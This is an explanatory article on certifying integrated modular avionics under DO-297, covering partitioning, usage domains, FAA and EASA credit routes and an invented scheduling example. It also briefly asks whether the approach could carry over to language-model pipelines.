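# Incremental certification of integrated modular avionics under DO-297, and whether it could work for language-model pipelines

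## What is integrated modular avionics, and why did it need its own way of certifying?

Integrated modular avionics (IMA) is an aircraft electronics design in which software for several functions, such as cockpit displays and navigation, runs on shared computers. In the older design, each function had its own computer. To approve shared systems, aviation authorities rely on a guidance document called DO-297, published in the United States in 2005 and in Europe, as ED-124, in 2007. Under DO-297, a manufacturer can gather evidence first about the shared computer, then about each program that runs on it, and then about the complete system. The earlier results can count towards the later ones, but only if the programs cannot disturb one another.

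### One function, one computer

In the older design, which engineers call a federated architecture, the autopilot runs on one computer and flight management, which plans the route and follows it, runs on another. These computers send each other data but share little else. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, Rushby (1999) called fault containment inherent in this design. A fault in one function's computer or software is unlikely to reach another function because the two share so little. One function can still send another bad data, but a designer can build the receiving function to detect and tolerate an erratic source.

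Giving each function its own computers requires many of them. Each computer needs its own power supply, cooling, space and maintenance, and a function that must survive a hardware failure needs several. Rushby's typical figures were four or more for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot and automatic landing, two for flight management and one for the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power. He counted as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large transport aircraft. Aviation Today's *Europe's Vision of Future Avionics* (2006) gave figures of up to 50 systems and 100 processor boxes for a large jet. Despite this duplication, a single failed processor could keep the aircraft on the ground, because a processor that belonged to one function could not replace a failed one in another. Shared computers let functions draw on a common pool of spares, although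 the systems of 1999 could assign them only at start-up and not in flight.

Rushby also saw a safety problem in the federated design. Engine thrust and pitch angle affect each other, but the autothrottle controlled one and the autopilot the other, and in turbulence each kept disturbing what the other controlled. Designers patched the problem with extra operating modes, and pilots sometimes lost track of which mode they were in. Rushby thought shared computing offered the best hope of dividing the work more rationally. That would require redesigning the functions, however, not just moving them onto one computer. The first airliner with shared computers still listed thrust management and flight management as separate functions.

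The hardware savings are easier to show. According to Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007), the avionics on Boeing's 787 weigh 2,000 pounds less than on earlier comparable aircraft, and the shared system eliminated more than 100 separate units. On the Airbus A380, sharing halved the part numbers among the processor units, so airlines have half as many types to stock, though the number of computers did not fall by half. These figures come from the manufacturers.

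Sharing removes the containment. A faulty function might monopolize the processor or the network, overwrite other functions' memory, or send the wrong commands to their actuators, the devices that move valves and control surfaces. Rushby judged it almost impossible for a function to protect itself, since its defences would have to run on the damaged computer. The shared system therefore has to provide the protection.

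### The parts of a shared system

On the Airbus A350, for example, a standard shared computer now handles the doors and evacuation slides, which a dedicated computer used to handle, according to Thales, the French company that supplies the aircraft's shared computers.

That shared computer is a module. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines a module as a component or collection of components, in hardware, software or both, that an authority can accept by itself or as part of a larger system. A platform is one or more modules, together with core software (the operating system and its supporting programs), that manages resources well enough to support at least one application. The program that deals with doors and slides is a hosted application, which has defined interfaces and performs its function only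 when installed on a platform. Its partition is the protected share of memory, processor time and communication that the platform reserves for it. The program in the next partition may serve a different system and come from a different supplier. The integrator is the company that fits all these programs onto the platform, decides which resources each one gets and checks the result.

EASA's IMA guidance applies once a platform hosts a second, independently developed application. If a platform hosts only one application, EASA treats the arrangement as federated, even if another company developed the platform.

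The Boeing 777, which made its first commercial flight on 7 June 1995 (Boeing, 2000), was the first airliner with the new design. Its Airplane Information Management System, built by Honeywell, ran ten functions in two cabinets of modules (Aviation Today, *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward*, 2003). The Airbus A380 entered service in 2007 (Airbus, *Flying for decades to come*), with 22 functions hosted on 30 shared units on one network. Boeing's 787 began airline service on 26 October 2011 (Boeing, *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead*, 2026). Aviation Today's *Boeing 787* (2005) had reported plans for its central system to host up to 80 functions. The A350 entered service with Qatar Airways in January 2015 (Airbus, *Preparing for the future*, 2015). Thales counts 35 functions on its shared modules, compared with 21 on the A380's.

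How the work on these aircraft is divided among companies matters as much as the hardware. About 11 companies wrote the functions that run on the A380's shared modules. On the 787, Smiths Aerospace built the computing platform around an operating system from Wind River, Rockwell Collins supplied the network, and Honeywell wrote the flight management software that runs on the platform. Smiths shipped its hardware to the application suppliers so that each could fit its own program to it. Such a supplier knows its own program and the platform's interface, but may know very little about the other suppliers' programs.

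### What certification asks for

Authorities certify aircraft, so even if a supplier obtains an approval for a computer alone, the company that installs it must still show that the computer is safe in that particular aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that section 25.1309, the general American safety rule for equipment on large aeroplanes, applies to equipment and systems "as installed on the airplane".

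To apply the rule, engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if a function failed or malfunctioned. They call each outcome a failure condition and rank its severity as no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A minor failure condition might give the crew a little more work, while a catastrophic one would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board.

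The ranking determines how much care the software needs. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition is Level A. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failure conditions, and Level E is for software whose faults have no effect on safety. DO-178C sets out the requirements for each level. It contains objectives for the software process, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. DO-254 is a similar standard for electronic hardware. ARP4754 covers the development of whole systems and of the aircraft itself, during which engineers assign the levels.

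Developing software to a high level is expensive, and sharing a computer can impose that expense on programs that would otherwise need only a low one. Suppose a program that logs maintenance data shares a processor with one on which the flight depends. If a fault in the logger can corrupt the other program, the logger can contribute to a catastrophe, so its makers have to develop it to Level A as well. Rushby pointed out that the same cost already discouraged useful extras in federated computers, such as continuous self-tests or messages for the pilot's information, since everything in an autopilot's box was likely to need Level A treatment. Reliable separation between programs removes the problem, because each program then needs only the level that its own failures call for. This worked in service on the 777, where the central maintenance function was Level D, the flight deck communications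 were Level C, and the gateway that moved signals between the aircraft's data buses was Level A. All three could share the same processing hardware, and Honeywell could still develop and verify them independently.

### The concerns about sharing

So the case for a shared computer depends on a separation that federated aircraft had without anyone having to demonstrate it. EASA lists seven concerns that follow for certification:

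- A failure in the platform, in an application or in equipment on the network can disturb or disable more than one function.
- Some failures can spread and produce several failure conditions together.
- Functions that use common hardware are no longer independent in their design.
- Identical modules, or the network that joins them, can all suffer the same fault or contain the same design error.
- Parts that different teams developed and verified separately may not behave as intended once all the applications are on the platform.
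- Poor management of resources can lead to conflicts over access and to behaviour that nobody can predict.
- The isolation mechanisms, or the settings that configure them, can be wrong and so fail to keep functions apart.

Some of these would remain even if every application were perfect. In August 2025 EASA ordered airlines to replace 27 shared modules of one type on the A350 within four months. Thales had found a quality problem in a circuit board that made the module more likely to lose contact with the aircraft's network. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0181* (2025), this could result in partial or total loss of some avionics systems or functions, perhaps with reduced control of the aeroplane. The order describes a danger rather than an accident, but it illustrates the first concern. A bad board in a federated computer threatens the one function running on it,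 but when a shared module loses contact with the network, so does every application on it, however well the partitions separate them. Rushby stated explicitly that partitioning does not protect a function from the failure of its own processor, and that only copies on other processors can. Partitioning addresses the additional hazard created by sharing, that one function's design faults can reach another.

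IMA needed its own guidance mainly because its parts are developed separately. In a federated system, all the software in a box is integrated and verified together. EASA notes that this does not happen on a shared platform. Each supplier verifies its own application, and the integrator wants to avoid repeating all of that work on the full system. With 22 functions from 11 companies, repeating it would cancel much of the savings from sharing, and the work would have to be done again whenever a supplier changed its program. An authority can use DO-178C to establish that a given application is sound, but it also needs reason to believe that the application will stay sound when it runs alongside others. That depends on the platform's properties and on how the integrator has configured it, because a mistake in the configuration table can defeat a correct isolation mechanism.

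Overall, EASA requires the applicant to show that the functions on the shared system are as isolated and independent as they would have been in a federated system of separate boxes. This standard is demanding, but it is also convenient. Nobody has to work out in the abstract how much isolation is enough, because that was already known from long experience with federated systems.

### How DO-297 came about

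RTCA's Special Committee 200 and EUROCAE's Working Group 60 wrote the guidance together. RTCA is an American organisation in which industry and government draw up aviation standards, and EUROCAE is its European counterpart. The committees had been at work for more than three years by April 2005, according to Aviation Today's *Reusable Software in Integrated Avionics* (2005). RTCA's version, DO-297, is dated 8 November 2005. The European text, EUROCAE's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development, Guidance and Certification Consideration* (2007), is for everyone involved in the process, including module developers, application developers, integrators and the authorities. Its stated purpose is to let them accumulate assurance incrementally towards the approval of an installed system, and it divides that work into tasks.

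Manufacturers were already using integrated modular avionics when DO-297 offered guidance on certifying them. The 777 had been carrying passengers for ten years by then, and Airbus had applied for certification of the A380 in August 1998. The FAA did not formally recognize DO-297 until *Integrated Modular Avionics Development. Verification, Integration and Approval using RTCA/DO-297* (2010), and EASA's equivalent dates from 2018. Neither agency makes the method compulsory, and EASA lets a manufacturer keep using an approach that the agency accepted on an earlier project if the new system is similar.

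### Language-model pipelines

Software built from language models is also divided into parts. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its context is all the text it receives for each output, which may include instructions, a user's request, documents and the results of earlier steps. Its tools are other programs it can call, such as a web search or a database query. A language-model pipeline consists of several model calls, or of agents (models that choose their own next steps), that pass text to one another and use shared memory or tools. A shop might have one model read customers' emails and pick out the complaint, a second look up the order, and a third write the reply and issue a refund. Its engineers have good reason to test each model separately, since the models may come from different companies and change at different times, but the customer deals with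 the combination. DO-297 sets conditions under which results obtained separately for each part still count once the parts are combined, and these conditions are explicit enough to check against a pipeline one by one.

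## What must be shown at each step, and how much credit does it earn?

DO-297 calls each intermediate approval an acceptance. In the definition the FAA quotes, acceptance is the authority's acknowledgement that a module, application or system complies with its defined requirements, typically in a letter or on a stamped data sheet. Its goal is "to achieve credit for future use in a certification project". Incremental acceptance means earning that credit in separate tasks, each counting towards the approval of the aircraft. An integrator can then add a module or application to a system without asking the authority to accept the existing ones again.

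Approval still depends on the installed system. The authorities use "applicant" to mean the company seeking approval for an aircraft, an engine or a modification to one. Acceptance gives the applicant a shorter inspection, because the FAA lets a project use an accepted component without examining its compliance data in detail. EASA uses the term "compliance credit" for evidence that a component has reached a set of certification objectives. Credit can be partial, in which case somebody has to meet the remaining objectives at a later stage.

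### The six tasks

Tasks 1 to 4 cover a new system, from its modules to the aircraft. Task 5 covers changes, and Task 6 covers reuse. DO-297 mainly addresses complex systems that several companies build, but the FAA applies it equally when one company builds everything and so fills every role.

The company that develops the module or the whole platform is responsible for Task 1, module acceptance. It builds the resources that applications will share and the mechanisms that sharing requires, such as partitioning and the health monitoring that detects faults. It verifies its software under DO-178C and its electronic hardware under DO-254, and it tests the equipment for heat, vibration, lightning and similar conditions. It gives application suppliers and the integrator a user's guide, the interface specifications and the usage domain, a list of conditions they must respect. It gives the authority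 documents such as a module acceptance plan, a requirements specification and a configuration index, which identifies the exact version of the module.

The applications may not exist yet when this work begins, so the developer has to rely on assumptions about how others will use the platform. EASA accepts working down from the functions of the aircraft, but it also lets a developer build the platform first if the applicant later shows that everyone has followed the platform's rules and that those rules satisfy the requirements of the complete system. One passage of DO-297 seems to allow only the first approach, since it calls for each level of requirements to be validated before the next level down.

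An application supplier carries out Task 2. It has to develop its program under DO-178C and characterise it by stating which resources the program uses and under what constraints it runs. For example, a program that must compute a new position ten times a second won't work on a platform that runs it once a second. The supplier checks these needs against the usage domain and passes on the program, its evidence and a request for resources and settings. If the supplier also wants the FAA to accept the application on its own, it has to describe the target computer, give the software level of every partition and list what the integrator still has to do in Tasks 3 and 4.

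In Task 3, the integrator brings the applications together on the platform, off the aircraft, and verifies that together they stay within the usage domain and that the configuration gives each application what its supplier requested. In the main planning document, the IMA system certification plan, the applicant states which company does what and which modules and applications are to earn credit. A supplier that writes one function and then leaves the project cannot plan the later steps, so the plan must also record what that supplier assumed about them, such as the resources its program would have.

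EASA allows the applicant to integrate and verify each application separately on the platform, relying on the platform's partitioning and resource management. The applicant need not verify every application again on the complete system. An authority could read one passage in DO-297 as requiring the full set of applications to be integrated together, but EASA does not insist on this.

In Task 4, the aircraft manufacturer, or the company that modifies the aircraft, installs the system and verifies that it works in the aircraft. EASA considers little of this work specific to shared computers. The applicant can propose omitting some ground or flight tests, but must justify each omission in the certification plan.

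Task 5 applies when a company changes an accepted module or application. The company works out what the change affects, repeats the relevant verification and reintegrates the component. In Task 6, an applicant reuses a module or application from an earlier project in a new one. The original developer has to make its data available to the new integrator, but can place the data in escrow with a third party if it does not want to hand them to another company. The FAA does not extend reuse to a complete system or its installation, because these are specific to one aircraft. It also expects developers to plan for reuse from the start. If a developer made no such plan and has no acceptance letter for the component, the next project has to treat the component as new.

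The FAA grants these acceptances from the bottom up, accepting an application only after the modules it depends on, and a system only after all its applications. The work itself can follow a different order, since EASA states that the tasks do not prescribe a project's organisation or sequence. An applicant can meet some Task 3 objectives during Task 2 or defer them to Task 4. It can also replace the six tasks with its own division of the work if it shows where each DO-297 objective is met.

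### The usage domain

A module's developer and its users may be companies that never meet, so they rely on the module's usage domain. EASA defines this as an exhaustive list of conditions, such as configuration settings and rules of use, that users must respect for the module to keep its characteristics. If they do, the module meets its functional, performance, safety and environmental requirements, the figures in its manual remain valid, and it continues to comply with the airworthiness rules. The developer's guarantees don't cover use outside those conditions.

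In Task 1 the platform developer writes the list of conditions. In Task 2 each application supplier checks its own program against the list, and in Task 3 the integrator checks all the programs together. The definition requires the list to be exhaustive. If the developer leaves out a condition that matters, no later step will test for it, and every supplier can honestly pass its check while the system is unsafe.

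Some of the conditions are physical. A module's environmental usage domain is the set of temperatures, vibration levels and other conditions for which its developer has qualified it. If the module sits in a cabinet with others, the relevant conditions are those inside the cabinet, and EASA wants the developer to consider every arrangement of modules that the cabinet allows. An integrator can then fill a cabinet with qualified modules and test only what their existing results do not cover. The same module may need new tests for another aircraft because, for example, a helicopter vibrates differently from an aeroplane. The FAA asks the integrator to justify any difference between the earlier test conditions and the new ones, or repeat that part of the testing.

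### An invented example

The following platform and its four applications are invented. The platform repeats a cycle of 100 milliseconds (ms). It keeps 10 ms of each cycle for its own work and gives each application a fixed share of the rest. One condition in its usage domain is that the shares, including the platform's own, total no more than 100 ms. Applications A, B and C take 40, 25 and 10 ms, which leaves 15 ms of each cycle free. The authority has accepted the platform and these three applications.

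A supplier now offers a fourth application, D, which needs 20 ms. D passes its own check in Task 2, since 20 ms is well within the 90 ms the platform offers applications. In Task 3 the integrator adds up the time all four applications need.

| Share of each cycle | Before D | D at 20 ms | D at 12 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Application A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Application B | 25 | 25 | 25 |
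| Application C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Application D | none | 20 | 12 |
| Total (limit 100) | 85 | 105 | 97 |

The set fails at 105 ms, although no single application has broken a rule. The integrator could take 5 ms away from A, which would bring the total to exactly 100 ms. But A's supplier verified its program with 40 ms and would have to show that 35 ms is enough, to make room for a function that may be unrelated to its own. A longer cycle would also make room for D, but A, B and C would then run less often than their suppliers had assumed, and the platform developer might have to reopen Task 1. It is simpler for D's supplier to rewrite D to finish within 12 ms, which brings the total to 97 ms and leaves 3 ms to spare.

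Several pieces of evidence have to be redone or produced for the first time:

- D's supplier repeats the parts of Task 2 that the rewriting affected. It reviews and tests the changed code again and shows that D finishes within 12 ms in the worst case.
- The integrator writes a new schedule, verifies it, and checks the whole set against every condition in the usage domain, including those on memory and communication.
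- The aircraft manufacturer assesses and tests the new function in the aircraft.

The platform's Task 1 evidence remains valid because neither the platform nor its usage domain has changed. The Task 2 evidence for A, B and C also remains valid because each program keeps its share of the cycle. EASA, following DO-297, calls a system composable if integrating a new application does not invalidate the verified requirements of the existing ones.

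The credit for A, B and C has limits. If D sends data to A, the two are functionally coupled, and the integrator has to examine what A does with the data. A new schedule can also cause problems even if A, B and C keep all their time. Suppose C reads a value that B computes, and the integrator moves B's share from just before C's to just after it. C then works with a value from the previous cycle, so somebody has to check whether C can tolerate the delay. All of this credit also depends on the platform's partitioning to stop D when its 12 ms are over.

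### Configuration data and tools

In the example, only a few numbers in a table set how much time each program receives. EASA wants companies to treat such configuration data like any other part of the software. They should develop the data to the same level as the component that uses them, so the schedule is Level A if the core software that reads it is Level A.

Engineers often use a tool to generate or check these tables. EASA notes that a tool may produce a faulty configuration that is hard to detect in later steps. If a tool could introduce or miss an error that nothing else would reveal, the applicant has to qualify the tool by showing that it is as trustworthy as the manual work it replaces. A separate standard, DO-330, explains how to do this at five levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

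A tool's qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool does and on the software it supports. A tool whose output becomes part of the system, such as a schedule generator, needs TQL-1 for Level A, TQL-2 for Level B, TQL-3 for Level C and TQL-4 for Level D. A tool that only checks something, and so could at worst miss an error, needs TQL-5 at all of these levels. If the applicant also uses the checking tool's results to justify skipping other verification or development work, the tool needs TQL-4 at Levels A and B, which requires stronger evidence that it works.

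A correct configuration can still be lost in service. Airlines keep general-purpose modules in stock and load the software when they install one, and several versions of the hardware and software are in use at the same time. Some combinations have no approval for flight. The FAA tells applicants to assume that every version of a module will turn up somewhere unless someone has purged the old ones from the spares. It strongly recommends that the system monitor its own configuration and detect at least the following:

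- software that does not suit the module on which it is loaded
- copies of one program that do not match across modules
- uncertified combinations of closely linked systems, such as the autopilot and flight management
- a configuration that is wrong for the aircraft model
- options that conflict with one another

When the system finds an invalid configuration, its warning should keep the aircraft on the ground until someone corrects the fault. An applicant that relies on mechanics to check the configuration has to explain which mistakes they are likely to make and why its procedure would still be sound.

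### Changes and open problems

EASA applies the rules on change long before an aircraft is certified. They take effect once a supplier has delivered a component for use in the next stage and the companies have fixed a formal baseline, an agreed version with which later ones are compared. Every later change must have an impact analysis that covers resource allocation, the platform and its modules, the applications, and any effect on credit already earned. The company then puts the changed component back into the system and repeats any tests the analysis shows are needed.

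Since these levels belong to different companies, EASA wants the companies to agree on how they will report changes and analyse the effects. In the invented example, D's supplier can analyse its own program, but only the integrator knows what else is on the platform. A's supplier cannot judge whether a new operating system version matters without knowing what the platform developer changed.

Known defects pose the same difficulty. Aviation software can go into service with unresolved defects, each recorded in what the authorities call an open problem report. A report about an ordinary computer concerns one function. But suppose the developer of the invented platform discovers that its clock service occasionally returns an old value. Whether this is harmless depends on what each application uses the clock for, which the developer may not know. EASA therefore requires the applicant to evaluate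 the effect of each open report on shared resources and services, and then on every aircraft function that uses them.

The remedy is often a workaround, such as an instruction to read the clock twice. The applicant has to make sure the workaround is in the user's guide, show that it is effective, and confirm that it has been fully and correctly implemented. EASA also recommends that all the companies rate the seriousness of problems on one scale, since a defect that looks minor to a platform developer may be serious for an application. The FAA's separate guidance, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), covers airborne systems in general.

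### Letters and authorisations

Within a single project, the applicant and the authority can agree on how much to repeat. Carrying credit from one aircraft to another is harder, and the FAA and EASA have taken different approaches to it.

Under the FAA's circular AC 20-170, issued in 2010 and amended in 2013, a company can request a component acceptance letter, which records that the FAA has accepted the compliance data for a module or an application. The letter does not affect the approval of the current aircraft, as its purpose is to help the next project. The FAA issues letters only to companies based in the United States, and only for components in an actual certification project, usually once that project is complete. It may issue one sooner for a component that does not depend on the rest of the system, such as an operating system or a general-purpose computing module.

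The company sends a data sheet and a cover letter that identifies the component. The data sheet includes the usage domain, the limitations, the assumptions behind each objective, how the parties settled any disputes, and the work that remains for Tasks 3 and 4. With this information, an engineer on another aircraft project can judge whether the earlier acceptance applies there. The new project can use the component without another review of its data if the component is unchanged, the new use respects the limitations, and the FAA's engineer has no concerns. The FAA can still ask for data on a specific point that it cannot settle another way.

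A letter covers one exact version of a component and becomes invalid if the component changes. The FAA can also cancel a letter, for example if the component contributed to an accident, or if its developer worked from faulty requirements that could reduce safety. Cancellation prevents new projects from reusing that version but does not ground the aircraft that already have it. If those aircraft need a correction, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, an order to their operators.

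EASA calls such letters "not feasible" in its own system. It can certify an aircraft or a change to one, and it can authorise a piece of equipment, but it has no legal way to accept a software component alone. It also cannot formally transfer credit from one aircraft to another. An applicant can still save work in three ways, which differ in how far EASA commits itself.

The applicant can build up credit within its own project, a process EASA calls incremental component qualification. The applicant defines what each component must achieve, holds a formal review when the component achieves it, and relies on the result in later steps. It must still demonstrate full compliance and remains fully responsible for doing so.

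Reuse is the route for components from earlier projects. The applicant again bears full responsibility, but EASA may agree to a lighter demonstration. For example, it might drop its reviews of software development and verification for an application it has seen before. EASA decides case by case, so a supplier cannot promise a customer that the reduction will apply.

A developer gets formal credit only through an equipment authorisation. A European technical standard order (ETSO) sets a minimum standard for a type of equipment, and EASA can authorise a manufacturer's product that meets it. ETSO-2C153 covers platforms and modules, while ETSO-C214 covers applications together with the authorised platform they run on. In 2017 EASA proposed making ETSO-C214 authorisations available independently of any aircraft, whereas the FAA ties its letters to a particular project. A product under ETSO-C214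 can be "open", meaning others may still add applications to it, or "closed".

| Authorisation | Credit | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| ETSO-2C153 | Task 1 for the platform or module | Tasks 2 and 3, and anything deferred to Task 4 |
| ETSO-C214, open | Task 1, and Task 2 for the applications that the additions do not affect | Task 2 for new or changed applications, Task 3 for the new configuration, anything deferred to Task 4, and proof that the product meets the system's safety requirements |
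| ETSO-C214, closed | Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Justification of how far the credit extends |

If the invented platform had an ETSO-2C153 authorisation, an applicant could treat its Task 1 as complete but would still have to deal with all four applications. If the platform and applications A, B and C had an open ETSO-C214 authorisation, the applicant would have to carry out Task 2 for D and show that adding D had not impaired resource allocation, partitioning or health monitoring. If that authorisation were closed, nobody could add D under it. EASA regards a closed product as equivalent to conventional equipment.

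Whichever of these routes it takes, and however much credit it receives, the applicant remains responsible for showing that every component is used according to its function, interfaces, usage domain and limitations. EASA warns that an authorisation does not by itself show that a platform is technically adequate for a given system. The applicant must also show that it has configured and installed the platform as the manual requires, and that unused functions are switched off or cannot interfere.

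### The FAA's draft of 2026

The FAA is moving towards the European arrangement. One of its planning lists, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, included a successor to its circular among the documents planned for 2021. The FAA published a draft of the successor on 4 May 2026 and accepted comments until 29 May, according to *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a list that ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, compiles for its members.

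The draft AC 20-170A, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, follows EASA's guidance closely, often word for word. It has the same three routes to credit and the same rules on configuration data, tools, changes and open problems. Formal credit would come from TSO-C153a and TSO-C214, the American counterparts of EASA's authorisations. TSO-C153a covers platforms and modules, while the original TSO-C153 covered only hardware elements. The draft would cancel the circular that describes acceptance letters, but it does not mention the letters or explain what would happen to those already issued.

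Both agencies also find DO-297's treatment of cybersecurity inadequate and direct applicants to the security standards that apply to their project. Complying with DO-297 is therefore not enough to show that a shared system is safe against deliberate attack.

The draft is not listed on the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, whose deadlines run into December 2026. This is expected once the comment period has ended and does not mean that the FAA has adopted the text. No final version had been found by early December.

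### How much credit carries over

The FAA says that incremental acceptance reduces certification effort both in the current project and in later ones. Neither the FAA nor EASA gives figures for how often companies reuse an accepted component or how much they save. Manufacturers' figures on weight and spare parts concern the hardware, not the cost of certification.

Credit seems more useful within a project than between projects, because DO-297 limits the reuse of accepted software to the same target hardware and the same operational use. The FAA concedes that this condition is hard to meet, because avionics hardware changes quickly and parts go out of production. A processor from the same family does not automatically count as the same hardware. If the new platform differs, the earlier acceptance does not carry over as it stands. The applicant has to show how the software meets all the objectives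 of DO-178 and DO-297 on the new platform, though the old evidence may still help.

These obstacles are smaller within one project. The applications usually stay on the same type of module, the companies already have agreements with one another, and the same authority has followed the work from the start. A supplier that corrects one application late in development can keep the evidence for the others if the impact analysis confirms that the change does not affect them.

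## How does partitioning keep applications apart?

In the invented example, applications A, B and C kept their credit when D was added because the platform keeps D out of their memory (spatial partitioning) and stops D when its 12 ms are over (temporal partitioning). Both serve fault containment, the requirement that a failure in one partition must not cause a failure in another.

A function that stops is often less dangerous than one that carries on with corrupted data. Rushby gave the example of Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft launched towards Mars in 1988. In his account, a buffer for keyboard input overflowed into memory that belonged to a critical flight control function, and the spacecraft was lost. Other accounts blame a faulty command from the ground, so the example may be historically wrong, but it illustrates a common problem in ordinary software, where a program writes a few bytes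 too many and the damage appears somewhere else.

Tests of the program that causes an overflow like this can also miss it, since that program may keep working perfectly. For this reason Rushby advised partitioning even between two Level A applications, although some engineers had suggested that such carefully developed programs could share a computer without it. Showing that a program does its job is much easier than showing that it has no unintended effects on anything else. The safety case for an aircraft also assumes that certain failures are independent. An autothrottle fault may be tolerable alone, but not if it also disables the automatic landing.

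### Rushby's gold standards

Rushby offered two standards for how much isolation is enough. Under the first, which he called the Gold Standard, a shared system must contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and every message between partitions travels on a dedicated line. This ideal system is an idealised federated aircraft. Designers and authorities can compare a shared system with it, but it is of little use to an application supplier, who cannot test a program on a computer that doesn't exist.

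The Alternative Gold Standard, which Rushby credited to engineers at the avionics manufacturer Collins, refers only to the real platform. It requires that nothing running in one partition can change the behavior or performance of software in another. If that holds, A behaves and performs the same whether the other partitions contain B, C and D, faulty versions of them, or nothing. A's supplier can therefore test A on the real platform with the other partitions empty, and the results will still be valid when the platform is full.

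The Alternative Gold Standard is hard to apply when applications exchange data. If C reads a value that B computes, C will, and should, behave differently when B's partition is empty. Taken literally, the standard would forbid every useful message. It has to allow the intended effects of communication and exclude all others, and Rushby thought it needed more work before it could serve as a standard for applications that interact. In practice, C's supplier tests C with a stub, a small program that stands in for B and supplies plausible values. The tests show how C behaves with those values, but neither they nor partitioning can show whether the real B will stay within the same range.

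EASA calls partitioning "robust" if it assures the intended isolation in all circumstances, including hardware failures, design errors in hardware or software, and anomalous behaviour. Because only the intended isolation is required, applications can still exchange permitted messages.

### Memory and devices

Spatial partitioning has to prevent software in one partition from changing another partition's program or private data, or giving commands to the other partition's devices. Most of this protection comes from hardware called the memory management unit (MMU) and from the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system.

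The processor has at least two modes. Applications run in user mode, in which the MMU checks or translates every memory address using a set of tables. The kernel runs in supervisor mode, and only the kernel can change the tables. While application A is running, the tables list only A's memory. If A uses an address that belongs to application B, the MMU blocks the access and the processor transfers control to the kernel.

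A program keeps data in registers as well as in memory. Registers are small stores inside the processor that every partition uses in turn. When the kernel suspends A, it copies A's registers into memory reserved for A and loads the values it saved earlier for B. A resumes where it left off on its next turn. Some systems use a simpler scheme in which each partition finishes its work within its window and starts the next one from a known state.

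The kernel has to handle every register that can affect an application's behavior, including obscure ones. If A changes the processor's floating-point mode and the kernel fails to restore it, B's calculations may give different results, even though A never touched B's memory. Rushby noted that processor design errors and gaps in documentation often make this difficult.

Devices need protection too. On most processors a program operates a device by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so the MMU can reserve a device for one partition. Two partitions can safely read the same sensor, but if both can send commands to a device, one could leave it unusable for the other. Rushby's solution was a separate partition that controls the device, checks requests from the others and passes on the acceptable ones. He cited another spacecraft, Clementine, to show the danger of omitting these checks.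 A software fault sent garbage over an unchecked bus, and an attached device treated it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

Some devices move large blocks of data into memory by themselves, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). On some hardware, these transfers bypass the MMU, so a faulty program could instruct a disk controller to overwrite another application's memory. The designer can prevent this by restricting the addresses the device can physically generate.

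The MMU can itself fail. Radiation sometimes flips a bit in a chip, and a flipped bit in an MMU's tables could send all of one partition's memory accesses into another partition's memory. Rushby preferred a simple MMU that only checks addresses to one that translates them, because a program could then reach another partition's memory only if it produced a bad address and the MMU wrongly accepted it.

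Partitioning can also work without the MMU. A tool can examine a program's machine code and insert a check before each memory access that it cannot prove safe in advance. Rushby cited a case in which these checks slowed the program by only 4%. But engineers then have to analyze each program, whereas they have to verify a kernel and its MMU only once.

### Processor time

Temporal partitioning requires that the service a partition gets from any shared resource not depend on software in other partitions. This covers the speed and delay of the service and the regularity of access, as well as the partition's total share of the processor. The usual method is a fixed timetable that engineers work out before the aircraft flies.

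Interrupts are the main threat to the timetable. A device normally signals that it has data by interrupting the processor. If one of B's devices does this during A's window, the kernel uses some of A's time to record the interrupt. The integrator could make A's window slightly longer to compensate, but A's timing would then depend on B's devices interrupting no more often than B's supplier had promised, and a broken device might interrupt constantly. Rushby concluded that under a fixed timetable the system should hold back each interrupt until its own partition is running, or do without interrupts and have the partition check the device.

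Partitioning adds delay. In the invented example, an event that occurs just as D's 12 ms run out has to wait 88 ms for D's next turn. For similar reasons, one partition cannot call another and wait for the answer. The calling partition leaves a request in a buffer and collects the reply in a later window. The system limits how many requests it can make.

A kernel can also decide during flight which task to run next, usually by priority, and limit each partition to a quota of processor time. Rushby thought this could work, but accounting for the time is tricky. A faulty partition might use up its quota in many short bursts, each of which forces the processor to switch between partitions. The switching could do more harm than the partition's own use of the processor, so the kernel would have to count the time each switch takes against the quota of the partition that caused it.

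### What happens when an application overruns

Suppose that an unexpected sensor reading sends D into an endless loop.

1. Before D's window began, the kernel set a hardware timer to 12 ms. D runs in user mode and cannot change it.
2. D loops until the time is up.
3. The timer interrupts the processor, which switches to supervisor mode and runs the kernel.
4. The kernel saves D's registers, loads the registers and memory tables of the next partition, sets the timer again and starts that partition on schedule.
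5. In the next cycle D gets another 12 ms. If nothing has reset it, it goes on looping, but it wastes only its own time.

This is enough if D was only calculating. If D had locked a shared device, the next partition might start on time but be unable to use the device. The kernel could break the lock, but D may have left the device halfway through an operation. This is another reason to give shared devices to a partition that manages them. If D was doing a job for A, the system has to notify A that the job failed, and A needs a sensible way to continue without the result.

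D may also have started an operation that continues after its window ends. Rapita Systems, which sells timing analysis for avionics software, describes a partition that begins a DMA transfer shortly before the end of its window. The transfer continues into the next window and competes with the next partition for memory. That second partition gets all its processor time but runs more slowly, so the partitioning is no longer robust. The operating system has to cut off a partition's use of every shared resource, not just the processor, at the end of its window. This addresses only partitions that run one at a time, and multicore processors can run several at once.

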